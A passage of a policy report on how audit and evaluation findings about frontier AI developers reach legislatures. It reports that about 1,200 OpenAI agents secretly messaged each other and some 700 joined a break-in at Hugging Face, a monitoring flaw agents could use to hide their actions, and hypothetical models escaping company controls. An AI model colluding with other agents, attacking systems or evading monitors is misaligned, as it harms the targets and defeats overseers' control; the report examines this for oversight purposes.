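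In an October letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep its prompts out of the public report, but developers need them to fix the problems. A public body can share more detail with a developer than it publishes, much as GAO's investigators used to brief the agencies they had tested.

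One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors. The companies' logs would probably show which. GAO has no general right to see them, but a congressional committee could demand them.

The report makes no recommendations. According to FedScoop, Walsh said this was because GAO had reviewed third parties' products, whereas its reports normally advise agencies. Without recommendations, the 180-day rule does not apply, and nobody has a legal duty to tell Congress what they have done about the findings. GAO planned to send copies to congressional committees, but any follow-up depends on the members who receive them.

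Hassan can follow up much more easily now than when she made the request. A ranking member can ask for an audit, but normally only the chair can call a formal hearing. After the Democrats won a Senate majority in November, she was able to promise an early hearing on AI risks and make legislation a priority for the committee she will lead. If her party had lost, the committee might not have acted on the report until it had a chair who was interested in it.

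### Why the report took 33 days to appear

GAO dated its report Friday 16 October and released it on Wednesday 18 November. GAO's rules let the member who requested a report hold back its release for up to 30 days after its date, in this case until Sunday 15 November. A full hold would explain all of the delay except the Monday and Tuesday, which could easily be due to scheduling.

A hold by Hassan is the most likely explanation, but the dates alone do not prove that she asked for one. The sensitivity of the material could also have contributed to the delay. Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had held a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all. He did not say when, and the debate may have ended before 16 October. GAO does not always take a month to release a report after issuing it. It issued and released *AI and Cybersecurity*, which covers a related subject, on the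 same day, 20 November.

The companies knew about the findings during those weeks because they had already sent their comments, but most members of Congress probably did not. The delay made little difference to Hassan's hearing, which could not happen until she became chair in January, but it could matter a great deal if a finding concerned a model about to be released. A requester who wanted to act quickly could choose not to use the hold.

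### The National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee

Members of the British Parliament have less control over what their auditors examine. The head of the National Audit Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons and decides which subjects to study. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs whose chair by convention comes from the opposition, can suggest subjects, which the auditor must by law take into account.

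Follow-up is more predictable than in Washington. The committee regularly holds hearings on the audit office's reports and questions the senior civil servant personally responsible for the department's spending. It then publishes its own recommendations, and the government normally replies to each within about two months. The government can still reject them, but whether a report gets a hearing doesn't depend on a particular member winning an election.

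The National Audit Office examines how the government spends money and may not question the merits of its policies. Its 2024 report on AI covered departments' use of the technology, and the Public Accounts Committee then held its own inquiry. A covert test of private chatbots would be hard to fit within the office's remit, but the office could examine whether UK AISI is good value for money and whether departments act on UK AISI's findings.

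### CAISSI's access to unreleased models

The Commerce Department's testing centre can see models that GAO cannot. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the centre access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre mainly looks at whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

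All this access is voluntary, so a developer can withdraw. Congress had not given the centre a permanent legal basis by the time of the agreements, although some members had drafted bills to do so. The administration can therefore reorganise the centre without asking Congress. The centre also has no equivalent of GAO's requesters, the members of Congress who expect a report and will notice if it does not arrive.

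The Commerce Department announced the three new agreements on 5 May and removed the details from its website within a week. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The deletion did not stop the tests, but it made it harder for a congressional office to find out what the companies had agreed to.

The centre later stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. OpenAI was among those urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a larger budget for their own examiner, though OpenAI may also prefer a single federal tester to separate state ones.

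The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, held the post for four days in April. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, has since also served as the centre's acting director.

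### The White House and early access to models

In early May the press reported that the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of AI models before release. The executive order that the president signed in June only invited developers to give the government early access to new models for safety checks, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article that draws on CNBC's reporting.

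The same article suggests that "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. It reports that the government temporarily blocked access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and that Anthropic negotiated for weeks before access resumed. In response to government requests, OpenAI said it would offer its new models only to trusted partners. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and told CNBC that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models.

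Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense. A company may formally make the decision while knowing that the government can make refusal very expensive, especially if the company hopes to sell to federal agencies. Legislators cannot easily judge which account is closer to the truth because the White House chose not to publish its framework for reviewing models. Without it, a committee cannot compare what officials did with a written rule or tell whether they treated two developers alike.

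In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. This is reasonable evidence that someone made the request, but it does not establish that the White House has altered or suppressed any finding. The centre had stopped publishing reports by August, apparently before this arrangement began, so the arrangement may not be why it stopped.

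Supporters of the arrangement argue that working closely with the president's staff could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since its budget is small and it has no permanent leader. Another argument is speed. If the centre finds a serious danger in an unreleased model, the White House can telephone the company's chief executive that afternoon, while a congressional committee would need time just to arrange a briefing. The president's staff are probably the most useful people to tell if the aim is to influence a release.

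Critics worry that the White House will politicise the centre's judgements, or soften them to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a matter of national security that calls for discretion and secrecy. He thinks this framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He also argues that officials should explain such important decisions in public.

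Congress would also have much less power to ask about the important conversations about a model if they moved from the Commerce Department to the White House, even if nobody there ever changed a word of a report. Commerce officials testify before committees regularly, and the public can request the department's records under freedom of information law. The president's close advisers usually refuse to testify, and that law does not cover the offices that exist only to advise him.

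The speed argument is a good reason to tell the White House about dangerous findings quickly, but it does not require the centre to stop telling others. The centre could alert the White House on the day of a discovery and send the relevant committees a confidential version shortly afterwards. The administration could object, correctly, that committees sometimes leak, but Congress already receives classified briefings on weapons and intelligence.

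A congressional committee could also, without a new law, ask GAO to examine what CAISI's 40 or more assessments found, why publication stopped and who received the results. GAO has a right to CAISI's records because the centre is part of a federal agency, but it has no such right to the developers' records. Developers might fear for their trade secrets, but GAO must keep such material as confidential as the agency would. The main doubt is whether the Commerce Department would cooperate, since NOAA, which belongs to the same department, refused to help GAO with its audit of DOGE.

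### UK AISI and Parliament

Britain's institute, UK AISI, has more money and a steadier position, but its formal relationship with the legislature is no stronger. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament set it up, so none requires it to send Parliament its findings. The science and technology secretary decides its priorities and answers for its work.

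The institute gets its access by agreement, and that access can be extensive. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI worked with the institute from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without any protections, and internal guidance on its safety policies. Anthropic has also given British and American government researchers access to its models at different stages of development. GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts and had no comparable access.

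UK AISI publishes research papers, testing software, reports on trends in AI capabilities and the results of some of its tests on named models. In its 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, the institute said it aimed to publish a selection of its results and would restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It also said that it did not aim to declare any system safe. If a minister tells Parliament that UK AISI has tested a model, that does not mean the model passed.

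MPs regularly question the secretary of state in the Commons, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can call ministers and officials to give evidence. But civil servants who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their ministers, so the head of UK AISI could not easily tell MPs that the government had ignored a warning. The National Audit Office does not answer to a minister and has a statutory right to the department's papers, but it would examine how well the institute spends its money, and its studies usually take months.

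In a May 2024 report on the governance of AI, the committee expressed concern at suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although ministers had intended it to do so. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to give the company's reasons. The government had announced the tests at an international summit about six months earlier, but the committee, which oversees the department, still did not know which companies had allowed them.

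## Audits required by law and who receives the reports

When AI testing is voluntary, a legislature may not know which developers have taken part, as the British committee found. A statute can specify who must be audited, how often, and who gets the report. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and a bill in Congress would go further. But neither the Illinois law nor the bill requires auditors to send their findings about a developer to a legislature, and neither do the comparable rules in California, New York and the European Union.

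### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but did not require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

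The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the Act does. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise.

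Each developer hires its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework that covers ten required subjects and whether it has followed that framework. The developer sets its own danger limits, so it can choose limits that are easy to meet.

The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. But the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or even note-taking. These rules protect secrets, but if a committee later asked how the auditor had reached a conclusion, the auditor could have little evidence beyond the report itself.

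Only the developer is sure to receive the full report. Within 30 days of getting it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act also lets these officials request a copy, though lawyers have differed over whether they receive one automatically or have to ask. The copy they can request is also redacted, so the right to ask adds little. The Act exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law. Its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation, but gave them no explicit right to do so.

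The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. A developer that hired its auditor late in 2028 could probably publish its first report in 2029 without breaking the law.

The General Assembly gets no copy, though its members can read the public version. They will also receive a separate yearly report from the emergency management agency, due by 1 January 2029. That report must contain anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, any changes the agency recommends to the Act, and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The agency could include audit findings in the last category.

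The agency and the attorney general may also forward individual incident reports to the Assembly, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. But Illinois defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights would not count if nobody was hurt, so an audit might be the only official document to mention it.

Developers must also send the agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are the Act's most frequent source of information about unreleased models. Officials must restrict them to people with a specific need to know, and the Act does not require officials to share them with legislators.

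The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The penalties apply to a developer that skips its audit, fails to publish the report properly or breaks its own safety framework. An audit finding could lead to a court case that would make much of the evidence public. But only the attorney general can bring that case, and the Assembly cannot require it.

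### What California kept and what it dropped

California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026 as Chapter 179, does not require anyone to undergo an audit. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers can then decide whether to hire one.

Companies may seek an audit to reassure customers or to prepare for lawsuits. Under the final text of SB 813, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a claim over harm caused by an AI system may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The bill's first AI version would have made certification by a private body a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Consumer lawyers and campaign groups objected that this would let companies cut corners, and legislators weakened the protection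 and later removed it.

IVOs must still report to the Legislature every year, but the content of those reports changed almost completely. In the earlier version, IVOs would have certified AI models and reported the combined results to the Legislature, along with the remedies they had prescribed, whether companies had complied, and whether existing safeguards were adequate. Legilist's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill still included a yearly report of this kind when it reached the State Assembly on 27 January 2026.

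Amendments after that date removed both the certification scheme and the report. A later amendment added a narrower report, which is still in the law. In it, each IVO must summarise its standards and methods and disclose any changes to the information in its application, as well as changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The IVO does not have to report its findings about any developer, and it may redact trade secrets and security details.

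Legislators did not explain in the amendments why they dropped the earlier reporting duty. One reason may be that IVOs no longer certify models, so they have no certification results to report. But IVOs could still have given the Legislature combined audit results. The opponents quoted in a 2025 committee analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, complained mainly about legal immunity, vague criteria and industry's lack of representation. None objected specifically to the yearly report.

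California also dropped a planned commission on AI standards that would have reported to the Legislature every two years on emerging risks and recommended new laws. In its place, the Government Operations Agency must report what its working groups of engineers and safety experts conclude about auditing standards.

The surviving IVO report could still alert a committee when an auditor starts to depend on money from one developer, so that the committee can treat that auditor's conclusions more cautiously. But an IVO cannot submit its first report until 12 months after its designation, so if the agency takes until January 2028 to set the criteria, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

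A companion bill, AB 1405, deals with who may carry out audits. The 2025 analysis describes a state enrolment system for AI auditors, with a public list where companies could find them. Enrolled auditors could perform audits that other laws require. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final text does not include that condition.

### Yearly incident reports in California and New York

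California's main law on frontier developers, SB 53, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but not to undergo audits. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's RAISE Act provides for a similar yearly report. In both states the information is anonymised and aggregated.

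These reports can help legislators decide whether to change the law. A rise in incidents where a company lost control of a model would be a good reason to hold hearings. It would be less useful for dealing with a current danger, because a committee would not know which company to summon. The reports also leave out any weakness an auditor has found that has not yet caused an incident. The New York bill described earlier, with its "third party verifier", would add audits to that state's rules.

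### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. It has the most detailed reporting timetable of the American proposals covered here.

The U.S. House bill would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. They would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The redacted report would also go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had signed up. A separate clause would require a developer that redacts a published document to send the Under Secretary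 the unredacted version. That clause appears to cover audit reports. If so, the federal regulator would receive more information than Illinois officials do.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, whereas a compliance auditor would only check whether the company had followed its own framework. The IVO's review would explicitly cover models the company used internally.

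An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report while it prepared a new release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the plan was good enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

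The developer would still choose and pay the IVO, which could make the IVO lenient. But under the bill, an IVO that kept quiet about a weakness to please one client could lose its whole business. If a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended a proper remedy.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would give Congress anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents every year from 2028. GAO would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs, including whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent of the industry. Neither report would include an IVO's findings about a particular company. Congress would have to get those from emergency notices or published audit reports, depending on how urgent the danger was.

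### An imminent danger, day by day

An IVO might discover that an unreleased model a company already uses internally can escape the company's controls and is about to make a large cyberattack possible. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by day 3, counting from the day of its conclusion. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model but has no deadline for deciding. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 3, the House and Senate commerce and judiciary committees must receive a copy by day 6, along with the Secretary's preliminary reasons.

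The developer would have until day 13 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would expire by day 48 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which could last 90 days and be renewed. The Secretary would have to notify the committees of a final order within three days. The Secretary would also have to publish the final order, with redactions, but not the provisional one. Committee members might therefore learn of the danger six weeks before the public did.

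Six days is faster than the months these committees would normally wait for a GAO report. But the rule applies only if the Secretary issues an order, and the Secretary usually has to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. If the developer fixes it, there may be no order and no notice to Congress. This could be good for safety, but legislators would not learn that a developer had come close to disaster.

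The committees would also hear nothing if the Secretary rejected the IVO's warning or failed to act on it. The Secretary must report to them twice a year on the use of the emergency powers. The required contents include orders, hearings and court cases, but not warnings that led to no order, so a committee could not tell whether the Secretary had dismissed warnings or received none.

Another clause in the bill could make the notices more useful by requiring the federal government, including the president, to use an emergency order whenever it restricts a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An intervention like the government's reported block on two Anthropic models might then require a formal order, which Congress would hear about within three days. Officials could still try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason for the restriction.

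### A serious weakness, day by day

Suppose an IVO has just told the Under Secretary that a company's precautions are adequate. The next day, the IVO learns that engineers often switch off the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Nobody is in immediate danger, but the favourable conclusion no longer holds.

The IVO must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer by day 7. The developer has until day 14 to describe its remedy to the IVO, which has until day 21 to judge it. By day 28 the Under Secretary must have both the developer's response and the IVO's opinion. This schedule is quick enough to influence a release if the Under Secretary puts pressure on the developer.

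Congress would not be told during those four weeks. The developer has to publish the IVO's regular reports, but not its supplemental ones. The next regular report might not be due until about day 180, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish the redacted version. A committee might therefore learn of the weakness seven months after the IVO did. If the IVO had found the same weakness just before finishing a regular report, the public version would have appeared in about a month.

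By the time the committee read about the failure, the company might have repaired the monitoring system and released the model. The regular report would still have to identify the failure if it was material, because the IVO must certify that it has left out nothing important. Members could then ask why engineers had switched the system off, but they would be too late to influence the release.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets state attorneys general sign up for supplemental reports as well as regular ones, so they might learn about a weakness months before the chair of a congressional committee does.

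### Whether secrecy rules would bind Congress

The bill exempts IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists could not use that law to get the unredacted version. The exemption would not allow the Commerce Department to refuse Congress, because the Freedom of Information Act states that it gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

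The Justice Department has traditionally applied this provision to requests from a chamber of Congress or a committee, usually through the chair, and treated individual members like the general public. Hassan, who remains a ranking member until the new Congress meets in January, is therefore in a weaker position than a committee chair. Even after an official request, the department could raise other objections, and the committee might need a subpoena.

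The committee also has to know that a report exists before it can request it. It would learn of a regular IVO report from the published summary and could then ask for the full text. A supplemental report has no public version, so a chair would have to ask whether any existed.

The exemption covers only the IVO reports. Compliance audit reports held by the Under Secretary would remain subject to the Freedom of Information Act, although the Act's protection for trade secrets would probably keep much of their content from the public.

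### Who decides what to redact

Some redactions are necessary, since a full report could help attackers or competitors. But in both Illinois and the federal bill, the developer makes the redactions, and it may also want to hide its failures.

Illinois lets a developer make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information. It must keep the redacted text for five years.

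The federal bill adds a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the list. This could remove much of what legislators most need to know, because an audit of safety precautions largely concerns those mechanisms. In the example of the monitoring system, the company could argue that even admitting the system was often off would help someone exploit the gap. That argument would be reasonable while the system was off, but much weaker once the company had repaired it. The bill does not require developers to restore redacted text once the danger has passed.

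The bill limits redactions in IVO reports to what is reasonably necessary. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can request a review, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide whether a redaction is justified. Members of Congress can't request a review themselves. They could ask the attorney general to request one, but would have to argue about text they had not seen. Illinois has no review procedure. Its attorney general could sue a developer for publishing an improperly redacted report, but would also have to argue without having seen the redacted text.

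Under both laws, the developer also writes the public summary of the audit. Many legislators will read only that summary, and a company could emphasise the favourable conclusions without redacting anything. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework, which should deter the worst summaries. The U.S. House of Representatives bill prohibits false statements in a developer's reports on new models and in its responses to IVO findings, but does not clearly extend this to the public summaries. A committee should therefore read the auditor's own report, even if much of it is redacted.

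### If federal rules replace state ones

The federal bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning independent auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It would probably displace the Illinois audit duty, although the word "new" could be read to exclude laws that already exist. The bill would also threaten the incident reports that developers send to officials in California, New York and Illinois, and without them the yearly reports to state legislatures would have little content. California's rules for IVOs might survive because they impose duties on auditors, not developers.

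A single national system has advantages. Frontier developers operate nationwide, and few people are qualified to audit them. If several states required separate audits, the same experts could spend much of their time checking the same documents.

The Illinois Act already allows for less duplication. A developer can satisfy its requirements by following a federal law that the state's emergency management agency has recognised as equivalent. If the developer then breaks the federal rules, it also breaks the Illinois Act, and the state attorney general can take it to court. The need to avoid duplicate audits is therefore a weak argument for displacing the Illinois law completely.

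The stronger objection to displacement is that Congress and the states would depend heavily on one federal department. The bill protects participating state attorneys general somewhat by letting them receive reports and seek penalties, but it gives state legislatures nothing comparable. If the Commerce Department ignored an IVO's warning, those legislatures would already have lost much of their own power to require information from developers.

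### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require a yearly independent audit of the company. However, developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

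The evaluators work with the developer, which passes their findings to the AI Office in a safety report on each model. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the evaluators do not normally report to it or other authorities directly. The developer must generally submit the safety report by the time it puts the model on the European market, and must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. The AI Office therefore gets the information at a more useful time than it would under a fixed yearly schedule. The public may see only a summary.

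The AI Office also has a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert in the Act. The Commission can then demand documents, examine the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can ultimately order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

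The Act requires the AI Office to inform a board of national representatives before the Commission uses these powers in response to an alert, but it does not require anyone to inform the European Parliament. The Commission must tell Parliament every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI need to change, and report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews help Parliament revise the law but would not normally include an evaluator's findings about one model. Members can question the Commission at any time, but they would be unlikely to know what to ask if the alert was confidential.

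### The reporting rules compared

The table includes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. "Full report" means the version before any redactions for publication.

| Rules | Who audits and how often | Who gets the full report | Who gets a redacted version or summary | What reaches the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer, every year from 2028 | The developer | State agency, attorney general and public, within 30 days | A yearly incident report from 2029; no separate copy of the audit |
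| California SB 813 | A state-designated IVO, if the developer chooses to hire one | The law does not specify | The law does not specify | A yearly report on each IVO's methods and independence |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No required audit | Not applicable | Not applicable | A yearly report on incidents, without company names |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | An auditor hired by the developer, every year | The developer and, apparently, the Under Secretary | Attorneys general and public, within 30 days | The public version only |
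| FRONTIER Act, regular IVO report | A licensed IVO hired by the developer, at least every six months | The developer and Under Secretary simultaneously; the US attorney general on request | Participating state attorneys general and public, within 30 days | The public version only |
| FRONTIER Act, supplemental IVO report | The same IVO, within seven days of a relevant conclusion | The developer and Under Secretary simultaneously | No public version; state attorneys general can sign up for copies | Nothing directly |
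| FRONTIER Act, imminent danger | The same IVO, within 72 hours of its conclusion | The Secretary of Commerce gets the referral | The public sees final orders, with redactions | Notice within three days, but only if the Secretary issues an order |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer, and the AI Office subject to confidentiality | The public may get a summary | General reviews of the law, not individual findings |

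## Auditors admitted by agreement and their freedom to report

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. For now, the outsiders with the most access to a frontier developer have it by agreement with the company. Their contract determines what they can examine, take away, publish, or tell officials.

### Clauses that can hold back a finding

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. A tester can publish research from its work only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. The tester must also keep confidential information secret, including its own work product, the output of any unreleased model, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, this duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative,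 so individual contracts may differ.

Suppose a tester working under these terms finds that an unreleased model is dangerously good at cyberattacks. The tester can tell OpenAI, but the finding is confidential, and nothing in the excerpts allows the tester to volunteer it to an official or a committee. The restrictions loosen once OpenAI releases the model, but by then the finding can't influence the release.

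A company has the most control over an auditor's report when it must approve the text before publication. It can delay the report without refusing outright, by asking for changes until after the release or the vote on a bill. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of that account. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but communications staff may also ask for changes that protect the company's reputation.

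A right to comment is weaker, since the evaluator can ignore the comments. But evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to accept softer wording.

Redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. If a committee learns only that a monitoring system had vulnerabilities, an executive can call them minor and members will struggle to dispute it without the details. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar case. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information,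 and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Some contracts give the company narrower review rights. When three research groups studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic limited its review to users' privacy, information that could help people misuse its products, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. "Confidential information" can still cover a lot, and a study of how people use a product is less threatening to a company than an audit of its safety practices.

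Evaluators also hold back when no clause requires it. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered several companies, that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. A committee deciding which company to summon would want those comparisons. According to a reader's comment under the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time.

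### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

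The researchers had seven questions to answer, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreed scope left out the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the infrastructure compromise was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried in The Indian Express. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months of the incident, but in less depth, and the outside researchers did not check it. A legislator could learn from the researchers how the agents had cooperated, but not whether OpenAI had repaired its defences.

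OpenAI first offered the researchers two days on site. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. Cotra said their view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days. They did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the final day. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its public report would probably have been wrong in places.

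The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, which they could read only in OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The researchers noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's work but were not confident they would have caught one. They considered a manual analysis infeasible in the time they had, though with more time they could at least have checked more of the AI's work by hand.

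OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some numbers. In response to its feedback, the researchers made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

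The changes of emphasis are the hardest for a legislator to assess, because the public cannot compare the drafts. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted it. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

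There are good reasons to believe them. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 in free model use for the experiments, and much of what the team published was embarrassing to OpenAI. But their assurance covers only the questions they had agreed to answer.

No law required anyone to tell a legislature about the incident. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The breach therefore need not appear in the yearly incident report to the California Legislature. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting was still voluntary.

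Congress could have acted without waiting for the researchers. On 30 July, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* called on it to hold hearings and obtain all the relevant incident reports and technical findings (Branch, 2026). Branch works for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. At such hearings, a committee could also have asked about the matters OpenAI kept out of the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper inquiries into the causes of such incidents, which it says could take weeks or months.

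### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period with access to its staff and systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

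In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over what these evaluators could publish. Its account rests mainly on two people familiar with the talks, who said this was still the case on 5 October. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October.

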